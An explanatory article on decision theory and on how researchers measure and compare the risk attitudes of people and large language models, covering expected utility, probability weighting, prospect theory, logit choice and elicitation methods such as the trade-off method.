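# Measuring and Comparing the Risk Preferences of AI Systems and People

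## Risk, utility and probability weighting

A risk preference, or risk attitude, is an agent's tendency to accept or avoid uncertainty about a choice's outcome. Economists and psychologists have measured risk preferences in people for decades, mostly by asking them to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. Researchers now give the same choices to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, and fit the same equations to the answers to compare the models with people.

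The main reason to compare the risk preferences of AI systems and people is that people now delegate decisions to these systems. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gives clinical triage and financial allocation as examples. In an example from *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), Nate and Kate both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one, and both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the mediocre restaurant. To choose for either of them, an assistant would need to know their attitude to risk as well as their tastes and the odds. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that users cannot specify in advance how much risk to take in every decision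 that might come up, and where their instructions don't cover a decision, the model's default risk attitude shapes the choice.

### Gambles and what they are worth

A gamble, or lottery, is an option whose possible outcomes each have a stated probability. Its expected value is the average of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of $50.

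Most people would take less than $50 in place of a 50% chance of $100. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) tested this gamble and several dozen others on 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. The median student valued it the same as a sure $36, which is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, here $14. It is positive for a risk-averse agent, zero for a risk-neutral agent, and negative for a risk-seeking agent. One person can be all three, depending on the gamble. For a 5% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $5, the median certainty equivalent was $14.

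Tversky and Kahneman inferred these prices from the students' choices rather than asking the students to name them. On each trial a computer showed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount in turn, a format called a price list. A second set of seven more closely spaced amounts then narrowed the range, and Tversky and Kahneman set the price at the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest the student rejected.

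### Expected utility

The oldest explanation of a positive risk premium is that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. A utility function u captures this by giving each outcome the value that the agent places on it. The expected utility of a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose u(x) = √x. The 50% chance of $100 then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is also the utility of a sure $25. The certainty equivalent is therefore $25, and the risk premium is $50 − $25 = $25. Any utility function that flattens as amounts grow (a concave one) produces risk aversion, while a straight line produces risk neutrality.

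John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s which preferences fit this formula. Their theorem rests on four axioms, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) in roughly this form, for any gambles L, M and N:

- Completeness: the agent finds L at least as good as M, or M at least as good as L. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
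- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between M and a gamble that yields L with probability p and N with probability 1 − p.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M if and only if "L with probability p, otherwise N" is at least as good as "M with probability p, otherwise N", for every p above zero.

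An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks gambles as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function u, and the converse also holds. The proof also shows how to find u. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists, and independence guarantees that the agent remains indifferent when an outcome within a larger gamble is replaced by its matching gamble.

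The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does any function made by multiplying u by a positive constant and adding any constant. Philosophers disagree about whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or only a convenient summary of preferences. Fitting a utility function to choices requires only the second view, so researchers can do it for an AI system without assuming that the system has desires.

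People break the independence axiom in a well-known way. The French economist Maurice Allais proposed two pairs of gambles in 1953, which Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, sets out as follows:

| Pair | Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $1 million for certain |
| First | 2 | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 3 | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing |
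| Second | 4 | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people choose option 1 and option 4, but no utility function allows both choices. The zero of utility is arbitrary, so we can set u(0) = 0, with amounts in millions. Preferring option 1 means that u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), or 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5). Preferring option 4 means that 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1). These inequalities contradict each other whatever the shape of u. The two pairs differ only in an 89% chance of an outcome that both options in a pair share. That outcome is a million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Under independence, a shared component should not affect the choice.

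Financial professionals often violate independence too. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a version of the problem in which payoffs depended on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index, and 53% gave the pair of answers that violates independence. A related violation, the common-ratio effect, appears when both probabilities of winning shrink by the same factor. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) gives the example of someone who prefers a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, yet prefers one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000.

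### Rank-dependent utility

These choices suggest that people do not give a 0.01 change in probability the same weight everywhere on the scale. From the 1940s onward, psychologists tried to account for this by replacing each probability p in the expected utility formula with a transformed value w(p), but this approach fails. *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2001) proves that if every outcome's weight depends only on its own probability, and the weights always sum to one, then w(p) must equal p, which gives expected utility again. If the weights need not sum to one, the theory can favor a plainly worse option. For example, if w(p) = p² and u(x) = x, a gamble that pays $100 or $99 with equal chances has a value of 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 99 = 49.75. A sure $99 has a value of 99, even though the gamble never pays less than $99. This violates stochastic dominance,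 the principle that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one must improve a gamble.

Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, found the way around this, which economists now call rank-dependent utility. The function w applies to the probability of getting a given outcome or anything better, and each outcome's weight is the difference between two such values. With the outcomes ordered from best (x₁) to worst (xₙ), the weight of outcome j is

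πⱼ = w(p₁ + … + pⱼ) − w(p₁ + … + pⱼ₋₁),

and the gamble's value is

RDU = π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ).

The function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, so the weights always sum to one. When w(p) = p, each weight is its outcome's probability and the formula becomes expected utility. *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility (1994)* slightly modifies the original axioms to make the mathematics sound.

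As an example, take a gamble with a 10% chance of 100, a 40% chance of 50 and a 50% chance of nothing, and let u(x) = x and w(p) = p².

| Outcome | Probability | Probability of at least this much | Weight | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10² = 0.01 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50² − 0.10² = 0.24 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1² − 0.50² = 0.75 | 0 |

The weighted value is 13, while the expected value is 30. Because utility is linear here, the certainty equivalent is also 13, and the risk premium of 17 comes entirely from probability weighting. An agent can therefore be strongly risk averse even if it values each additional unit of money equally.

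A convex function like p² shifts weight toward the worst outcomes, which Diecidue and Wakker call pessimism. In their example, a pessimist facing equal chances of 30, 20 and 10 might give half of their attention to the 10, a third to the 20 and a sixth to the 30. If the 20 changes to 0, the 10 is no longer the worst outcome and gets less attention, although its probability is the same. A concave w does the opposite and produces optimism. Some papers instead apply the function to the probability of an outcome or anything worse, which makes the pessimistic curve concave, so comparing published curves requires checking the direction of ranking first.

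### The weighting functions that describe people

Most studies find an inverse-S probability weighting curve, which is steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in between. The curve lies above the diagonal for small probabilities and below it for moderate and large ones, so people are neither consistently optimistic nor consistently pessimistic. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability has more effect the closer it is to impossibility or certainty. For example, raising the chance of a prize from 0.9 to 1.0 matters more to people than raising it from 0.6 to 0.7.

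Two formulas dominate the literature. Tversky and Kahneman used

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where a γ of 1 gives the diagonal and smaller values bend the curve. Their median estimate for gains was 0.61. Prelec derived another form from axioms about common-ratio choices:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

Here α sets the curvature. As α approaches 1 (with β = 1), the curve approaches the diagonal, and as α approaches 0, it becomes a step, almost flat except at the two ends. The parameter β moves the curve up or down, and a larger β makes it more convex. When β = 1, the curve crosses the diagonal at 1/e, about 0.37, for any value of α, which is close to the crossing point of about one third in Prelec's summary of the experimental estimates.

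The formulas give these weights for a best outcome of probability p, beside the pessimistic p² for contrast:

| p | Tversky–Kahneman, γ = 0.61 | Prelec, α = 0.65, β = 1 | p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A curve of this shape is consistent with the Allais choices. Under rank-dependent utility, someone can prefer both option 1 and option 4 only if 1 − w(0.99) is greater than w(0.11) − w(0.10). With γ = 0.61, the first difference is about 0.088 and the second about 0.009, so raising a probability from 0.99 to 1 adds roughly ten times as much weight as raising it from 0.10 to 0.11. These figures are only a rough guide, because Tversky and Kahneman recommended their formula for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

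Choices at a single probability cannot separate the effects of utility from those of probability weighting. The median student valued a 50% chance of $100 at $36, which fits a straight-line utility with w(0.5) = 0.36. It fits expected utility equally well, with u(x) = x^0.68 and no distortion of probability. For a 5% chance of the same prize, the first account allows risk seeking, while the second allows only risk aversion.

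### Gains, losses and a reference point

Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman introduced in the same 1992 paper, extends rank-dependent utility by treating losses differently from gains. The agent judges outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, often the current position, rather than as total wealth. The theory applies rank-dependent weighting to gains and losses separately, with a weighting function for each, and adds the two results to get the gamble's value. For a gamble with both gains and losses, the weights need not sum to one.

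The utility function, which prospect theorists call the value function, also changes at the reference point:

v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^b for losses.

The median exponents a and b were both 0.88, which makes the function slightly concave for gains and slightly convex for losses. The median coefficient of loss aversion, λ, was 2.25, meaning that a loss counted 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. In the raw answers, the median student required an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

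Together the curves predict what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern, visible in their median answers:

| Gamble | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | −$9 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $17 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | $3 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$11 |

People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. The first and third rows of the table correspond to buying lottery tickets and buying insurance. The whole pattern held for 22 of the 25 students, but it did not reflect a general trait. A student's risk aversion in one kind of gamble barely predicted the same student's risk aversion in some of the others. An estimate of how risk averse someone is therefore depends heavily on which row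 the questions come from.

### Weighting as an attitude to risk

Psychologists have usually treated the weighting function as a description of how people depart from good reasoning. The philosopher Lara Buchak uses the same mathematics for a theory of rational choice. In Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, a summary of the 2013 book, the argument starts by rewriting expected utility as a series of increments. Order the outcomes from worst to best. The agent is sure of the worst one, and each better outcome adds an increment of utility, which the agent receives with the probability of doing at least that well. Risk-weighted expected utility passes that probability through a risk function r:

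REU = u(x₁) + r(probability of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(probability of xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

For the gamble above, with r(p) = p², this gives 0 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.01 × 50 = 13, which equals the rank-dependent value.

Buchak gives the example of a choice between a stable job, with a utility of 4, and a start-up with a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly above the job's 4, so an expected utility maximizer joins it. With r(p) = p², the start-up's value falls to 3.10, and with r(p) = √p it rises to 4.88. All three agents agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, but they differ in how much they care about the worse outcomes relative to the better ones. Buchak considers this a third component of rational decision-making, alongside utilities and probabilities.

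An agent can give an outcome a low decision weight and still judge its probability correctly. Neth's example is Bob, who values money linearly, believes that a coin is fair, and will pay no more than 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads. Someone who inferred probabilities directly from betting prices would conclude that Bob thinks heads has a 10% chance. Diecidue and Wakker accept that pessimism can be either an irrational belief that bad events happen more often or a deliberate decision to give bad outcomes more attention. Both can lead to the same choices, so to tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask for the agent's probabilities separately, or state the probabilities and check that the agent has understood them.

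Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, defends expected utility by arguing that it can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. A common way to attempt this is to include the risk in the description of the outcomes. On this view, Kate values a reliable table more than Nate does, and ending up with nothing is worse after refusing a certain million than after a long shot. Buchak argues at length in her book against treating risk-weighted utility as expected utility with more complicated outcomes. If "nothing" is a different outcome in each Allais pair, the pairs no longer share a component, and the answers cannot violate independence. Experimenters who want to test independence therefore have to fix the outcomes in advance, usually as the stated amounts of money.

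### Choice noise and the logit rule

People often answer the same question differently on different days, which none of these theories, taken literally, allows. Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in sessions several days apart, and across students the certainty equivalents from the two sessions correlated at only 0.55 on average. A fitted model therefore needs a rule that turns the values of the options into probabilities of choosing them.

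The usual one is the logit choice rule, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. If option A has value V(A) and option B has value V(B), then

P(choose A) = exp(V(A)/τ) / [exp(V(A)/τ) + exp(V(B)/τ)].

The scale parameter τ sets the amount of choice noise. The formula follows from assuming that the agent adds a random disturbance to each option's value and picks the option with the larger total. Each disturbance is a draw from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but skewed, multiplied by τ.

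Suppose the rank-dependent agent from the earlier example, who values the gamble at 13, chooses between the gamble and a sure 15. The agent takes the gamble about 2% of the time with τ = 0.5, about 27% with τ = 2, and about 48% with τ = 20. If the sure amount is 13, the agent takes the gamble half the time whatever τ is. The certainty equivalent is thus the sure amount at which the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and τ determines how sharply the choice probabilities change as the sure amount moves above or below it.

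The logit rule is one of several possible choice rules, and a model also needs a utility function and a probability weighting function. Stott (2006) fitted 256 combinations of the three to people's choices, all of them versions of cumulative prospect theory. The best used a power utility function, Prelec's weighting function and the logit rule.

### How a language model answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities:

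P(token i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting of the software. The program then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. Suppose that a prompt asks for "A" or "B" and the scores are 2 and 1, with every other token negligible. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "A" 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at 2 it is 62%. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

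This is the logit choice rule in different notation. Buchanan and Foster prove that the correspondence is exact for single-token answers, with the scores corresponding to the values V and the temperature to the scale τ. A person's values are hidden, so a researcher has to infer them from choices, but the researcher can read the scores of an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, directly from one run.

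The result concerns the rule for choosing and doesn't show that the scores express coherent preferences. The formula will turn any set of scores into probabilities, including scores that rank A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate prompts. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the axioms of rational choice as restrictions to test. They also have to assume that the ratio between a gap in scores and the corresponding gap in utility is the same in every prompt. Temperature also complicates comparison with people. Doubling it halves the effect of every gap in scores, so a model's apparent choice noise depends partly on a setting that the experimenter or provider chose.

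Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the weights of their leading models, so researchers studying these models ask the same question many times and count the answers. Each repeat is a fresh conversation, so the model's earlier replies cannot influence it, whereas a person would remember their earlier answers. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (here a made-up currency) and each of eleven sure amounts from 5 to 15, and presented each choice 50 times at a temperature of 1. More repeats give more precise estimates. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had 120 replies per decision problem from each commercial model and 480 from each open-weight one, which gave margins of error of about 9 and 4.5 percentage points respectively for choices near an even split. Some commercial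 services do not accept a temperature setting, so experimenters have to use the provider's default.

How to measure a model's choice also depends on whether it writes out its reasoning first. With reasoning off, the model can answer in a single token, and the scores for "A" and "B" show how likely it is to choose each option. Buchanan and Foster liken such answers to fast, intuitive human judgment. With reasoning on, the model generates many tokens before the final letter. Chance can affect each one, and the resulting text may leave only one plausible answer. The scores for the final letter then describe only the choice that follows from that line of reasoning. To estimate how often the model would choose each option overall, one has to run it repeatedly from the start. Users cannot switch reasoning off in several leading models, so the single-token method is not available for those models.

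Pooling repeated samples across versions of a prompt can make a consistent order effect look like indifference. Foster had models play a two-player game in which one side wins by matching the other's choice, and varied the order in which the options appeared. When neither option had a higher payoff, the open-weight model Gemma 4, with reasoning on, chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies. Pooled over both orders, its choices split evenly between the two actions, as an indifferent agent's might under the logit rule, even though none of them were random. An even split therefore indicates a certainty equivalent only if it also appears within each version of the prompt.

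## Choosing gambles that separate utility from probability weighting

Even questions about several probabilities can fail to distinguish a curved utility function from a distorted weighting function. Suppose agent A maximizes expected utility, with u(x) = √x and w(p) = p, while agent B has linear utility, u(x) = x, and the pessimistic weighting function w(p) = p². For a gamble that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise, A's expected utility is p√x, which is the utility of a sure p²x. B also values the gamble at p²x. Their certainty equivalents are therefore the same for every prize and probability. They also make the same choice between any two gambles of this kind, since both prefer the one with the larger p²x.

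The two agents come apart once the low outcome is no longer zero. Take a 50% chance of 100, otherwise 36, with an expected value of 68. A's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so A's certainty equivalent is 64. B is sure of 36 and gives a weight of 0.25 to the further 64, so B's certainty equivalent is 36 + 16 = 52. For any gamble that pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, the gap between them is

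2p(1 − p) × √y × (√x − √y).

The gap is zero when y is zero and small when y is close to x or when p is close to 0 or 1. With a top prize of 100 and even odds, it is largest at y = 25, where it reaches 12.5.

The same problem affects the formulas that researchers usually fit. With a power utility function u(x) = x^a and Prelec's weighting function, a gamble that otherwise pays nothing has the certainty equivalent

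CE = x × exp(−(β/a)(−ln p)^α).

Answers to such questions determine α and the ratio β/a, but not β or a separately. Agent A has a = 0.5 and β = 1, while agent B has a = 1 and β = 2, so the ratio is 2 for both. Researchers commonly set β to 1 so that they can estimate a, but doing this with B's answers gives a = 0.5 and α = 1, which are A's parameters.

### Price lists for certainty equivalents

The simplest procedure is a price list like Tversky and Kahneman's, which pairs one gamble with a rising series of sure amounts. The spacing of those amounts limits how precisely the list can measure the gamble's certainty equivalent. Einsiedler (2026) notes in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that no answer to such a list can put the certainty equivalent outside the range of the prizes.

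Choices between gambles are a safer way to measure risk preferences than stated prices. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, used choices because the framing of a pricing question can change the apparent risk attitude. People tend to name a high price when asked to sell a gamble, which looks like risk seeking, and a low price when asked to buy one, which looks like risk aversion.

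The traditional method for deriving a utility function from certainty equivalents assumes expected utility. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) describes its basic form. The experimenter sets u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, finds the certainty equivalent of a p chance of 100 for several values of p, and assigns each certainty equivalent a utility of p. Agent B's certainty equivalent is 100p², so the method produces a square-root utility function even though B's utility is linear.

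The probability-equivalent method, which follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, varies the probability of the prize instead of the sure amount. It also fails to distinguish A from B, because both are indifferent between a sure 25 and a 50% chance of 100. In the lottery-equivalent method, the agent compares two gambles that each pay nothing if lost. This avoids comparisons between a gamble and a sure amount, where people depart most from expected utility, but it cannot distinguish A from B either, because they give the same answers to all its questions.

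A chained version of the certainty-equivalent method, which uses only 50% gambles and repeatedly finds midpoints, can detect that an agent does not maximize expected utility. Both agents value a 50% chance of 100 at 25, and a 50% chance of 25 at 6.25. For an even gamble between 25 and 100, A's certainty equivalent is 56.25 and B's is 43.75. Under expected utility, each agent's last two answers have a quarter and three quarters of the utility of 100, so an even gamble between them should be worth 25. A does value that gamble at 25, but B values an even gamble between 6.25 and 43.75 at only 15.6. This shows that B does not maximize expected utility, but not what B's utility function is.

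Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by choosing a probability that people do not distort. Wakker and Deneffe describe earlier work that treated 1/2 as undistorted, and a later study that used 1/3, which is close to where the average person's weighting curve crosses the diagonal. Even if people do not distort a probability on average, a given person may. There is also no reason to assume that a language model has the same crossing point without measuring it.

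### The Holt–Laury list

In each of the ten rows of Holt and Laury's list, the agent chooses between a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both gambles and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. The usual score is the number of safe choices, which is four for an agent that maximizes expected value.

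A and B each make six safe choices, even though none of the payoffs is zero. A becomes indifferent when the chance of the higher payoff is about 63%, and B when it is about 67%, but the list has no row between 60% and 70%. Adding a row at 65% would separate them, since A would take the riskier gamble and B the safer one. But even a longer list would give only one switching point, which cannot determine both the curvature of utility and the curvature of the weighting function. A researcher who assumes expected utility will read six safe choices as evidence of concave utility, which is right for A and wrong for B.

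### The three lists of Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen

Combining lists with different probabilities gives more to work with. Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010), in *Risk and Time Preferences*, designed three lists for an experiment with 181 Vietnamese villagers. They wanted to estimate the exponent σ of a power utility function, the curvature α of Prelec's weighting function with β set to 1, and loss aversion λ. Amounts are in thousands of dong:

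| List | Rows | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 30% chance of 40, otherwise 10 | 10% chance of a prize that rises from 68 to 1,700, otherwise 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 90% chance of 40, otherwise 30 | 70% chance of a prize that rises from 54 to 130, otherwise 5 |
| 3 | 7 | Even chance of a small gain or a small loss | Even chance of gaining 30 or losing an amount that falls from 21 to 11 |

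Participants named the row at which they would switch to the riskier option. They could switch in the first row or never switch. The experimenters then drew one of the 35 rows at random and played the gamble the participant had chosen in that row for real money.

The first two lists separate utility from probability weighting because each affects the switch points differently. More concave utility delays the switch in both lists. An inverse-S weighting curve brings the switch forward in list 1, because it overweights the 10% chance of the large prize, and delays it in list 2, because it underweights the 70% chance. Suppose someone switches at row 7 in both lists. The list 1 switch fits any equal values of σ and α from 0.4 to 1. The list 2 switch fits pairs such as σ = 0.8 with α = 0.6, 0.7 with 0.7, and 0.6 with 0.8, so only σ = 0.7 with α = 0.7 fits both.

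Agent A switches at row 12 in list 1 and row 6 in list 2, and agent B switches at rows 13 and 9, so the lists distinguish them. Tanaka and colleagues' table gives the correct estimates for A, σ = 0.5 and α = 1. For B, it gives σ = 0.3 and α = 0.9, which means sharply curved utility and almost undistorted probabilities, the opposite of the truth. Prelec's function with β = 1 cannot take the shape p², so the fitted utility function has to be more curved to match B's caution. Letting β vary would allow the right answer, but two switching rows cannot determine three parameters.

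The third list gives a range for λ once σ is known. Both options have even odds in every row, so if the same weighting function applies to gains and losses, w(0.5) multiplies every term and cancels out. Someone who switches at row 4 prefers "win 1 or lose 4" to "win 30 or lose 21" in row 3, but prefers "win 30 or lose 16" to "win 1 or lose 4" in row 4. With σ = 1, the first preference means 1 − 4λ > 30 − 21λ, so λ is above 1.71. The second means 1 − 4λ < 30 − 16λ, so λ is below 2.42. With σ = 0.2, the same switch puts λ between 1.88 and 2.31. Tanaka and colleagues chose the amounts so that the ranges would stay similar whatever σ was.

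Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, gave versions of these lists with roughly halved payoffs to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all since superseded. They ran the three lists 300 times per model. They told the model to reply only with the last row in which it would take the safer option. In the 14-row lists, this had to be a number from 1 to 13, so the model could not choose the riskier option in every row. In the first row of the second list, both options have an expected value of 19.5. An agent with convex utility and undistorted probabilities would take the riskier option there and in every later row, but could not report this. Jia and colleagues estimated that all three models were risk averse in every run, but the answer format excluded some risk-seeking answers.

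### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe's own method, which they call the trade-off method, measures utility without assuming a formula for either function. The agent compares two gambles with the same probabilities, as follows:

1. Fix a probability, here 0.5, two reference outcomes, here 1 and 9, and a starting outcome x₀, here 16.
2. Find the x₁ that makes the agent indifferent between "50% chance of x₁, otherwise 1" and "50% chance of 16, otherwise 9".
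3. Put x₁ in place of 16 and find x₂ in the same way. Continue until the outcomes cover the range of interest.

In each question, the agent gives up the difference between 9 and 1 on one side of the gamble in return for a higher prize on the other. Under rank-dependent utility, the indifference in step 2 means that

w(0.5)u(x₁) + [1 − w(0.5)]u(1) = w(0.5)u(16) + [1 − w(0.5)]u(9),

which rearranges to

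u(x₁) − u(16) = [1 − w(0.5)] / w(0.5) × [u(9) − u(1)].

The right-hand side is the same for every question, so u(x₂) − u(x₁) and every later difference equal it too. The outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are therefore equally spaced in utility, whatever w(0.5) is. The table adds an agent C, which has A's utility function and B's weighting function.

| Agent | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
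| A: u = √x, w = p | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 144 |
| B: u = x, w = p² | 16 | 40 | 64 | 88 | 112 |
| C: u = √x, w = p² | 16 | 100 | 256 | 484 | 784 |

B's outcomes rise by 24 each time, as they should if utility is linear. A's rise by 20, 28, 36 and 44, so each extra unit of money adds less utility for A. C asks for much more than A does, because C gives the better outcome less weight. But the square roots of the outcomes are evenly spaced for both A (4, 6, 8, 10 and 12) and C (4, 10, 16, 22 and 28).

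The reference outcomes must all lie below the measured range, or all above it. Otherwise the better and worse outcomes of a gamble can swap places partway through the sequence, which changes their weights. If the sequence for B starts at 4 instead of 16, the first comparison includes a gamble between 4 and 9, in which 9 is now the better outcome. B's answers are then 18, 42 and 66, so the first step is 14 and the others are 24, which makes B's linear utility look concave. Under cumulative prospect theory, the outcomes must also be all gains or all losses.

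An agent can also produce evenly spaced answers without weighing anything, by adding the same amount every time. In Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, 16 of 81 participants gave such answers. The size of the step gives some evidence of how an agent reached its answers. In the example, an agent that calculates expected values will add 8 each time, since the odds are even and the reference outcomes differ by 8. B adds 24, which suggests it is not calculating expected values.

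Wakker and Deneffe compared their method with the older ones by having people choose between two operations. The number of years a patient would live depended on the operation and on which of two diseases the patient had. Participants did not know the exact probabilities of the diseases, and the method did not need them. Starting from 6 years, the average answers of 41 participants, labelled x₁ to x₄, were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Under expected utility, the certainty equivalent of an even gamble between 6 years and a participant's own x₄ should equal that participant's x₂. The average certainty equivalent was 15.2 years, below the average x₂ of 17.0. The discrepancy was larger with the probability-equivalent method, which asked what probability of x₄ would make a gamble between x₄ and 6 years as good as a certain x₁. Expected utility implies 0.25, but the 20 people who answered this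 question gave an average of 0.535.

In a similar experiment with money, people's certainty equivalents were less cautious than they were for years of life. The trade-off answers showed no significant difference in utility curvature between the two, so Wakker and Deneffe attributed the extra caution for years of life to larger departures from expected utility. An analyst who assumed expected utility would instead have concluded that utility curves more sharply for life than for money. A comparison between people and a model could go wrong in the same way if it relied on certainty equivalents alone.

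### From utility steps to decision weights

*Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (Abdellaoui, 2000) added a second stage that measures w. With u(x₀) = 0 and u(x₄) = 1, the outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃ have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For each of these three outcomes, the experimenter finds the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between receiving that outcome for sure and taking a gamble that pays x₄ with probability p and x₀ otherwise. The gamble's value is w(p), so w(p) equals the sure outcome's utility.

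| Utility of the sure amount | A's sure amount | A's matching p | B's sure amount | B's matching p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 36 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 64 | 0.50 | 64 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 0.75 | 88 | 0.87 |

For A, each weight equals the probability. For B, w(0.50) = 0.25, w(0.71) = 0.50 and w(0.87) = 0.75, which are points on the curve p². The probability-equivalent method uses similar questions, but it failed earlier because it tried to obtain utility from the answers. Here the utilities are already known, so the answers give the weights. When Abdellaoui applied the two stages to people, their utility functions were concave for gains and convex for losses.

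Four utility steps can't be used to measure weights below 0.25, and weighting is most interesting at small probabilities. We can either use more steps or fix the probability and find the certainty equivalent, as *Choice-based elicitation and decomposition of decision weights for gains and losses* (2005) did for events with unknown probabilities. For example, A values a 5% chance of 144, otherwise 16, at 19.4. Linear interpolation between the known utilities of 16 and 36 gives 19.4 a utility of 0.042 instead of the true 0.05. The utility steps therefore need to be closer together at the bottom of the range.

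*A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function* (Bleichrodt and Pinto, 2000) presents a second parameter-free method, alongside Abdellaoui's. The most common curve was again an inverse S, and weighting mattered most for probabilities near 0 and 1. The curve was generally higher than in studies of money, so a weighting function measured with one kind of outcome may not apply to another.

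### How errors pass down the chain

In the trade-off method, each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Suppose that A gives x₁ as 40 instead of 36 and then answers perfectly. The sequence becomes 16, 40, 69.3, 106.6 and 151.9, and the error grows from 4 to almost 8. The researcher gives 40 a utility of 0.25, although its true utility on a scale from 16 to 151.9 is 0.279. In the second stage, A matches a sure 40 with a probability of 0.279, and the researcher records w(0.279) = 0.25. This makes A appear slightly pessimistic, even though A does not distort probabilities.

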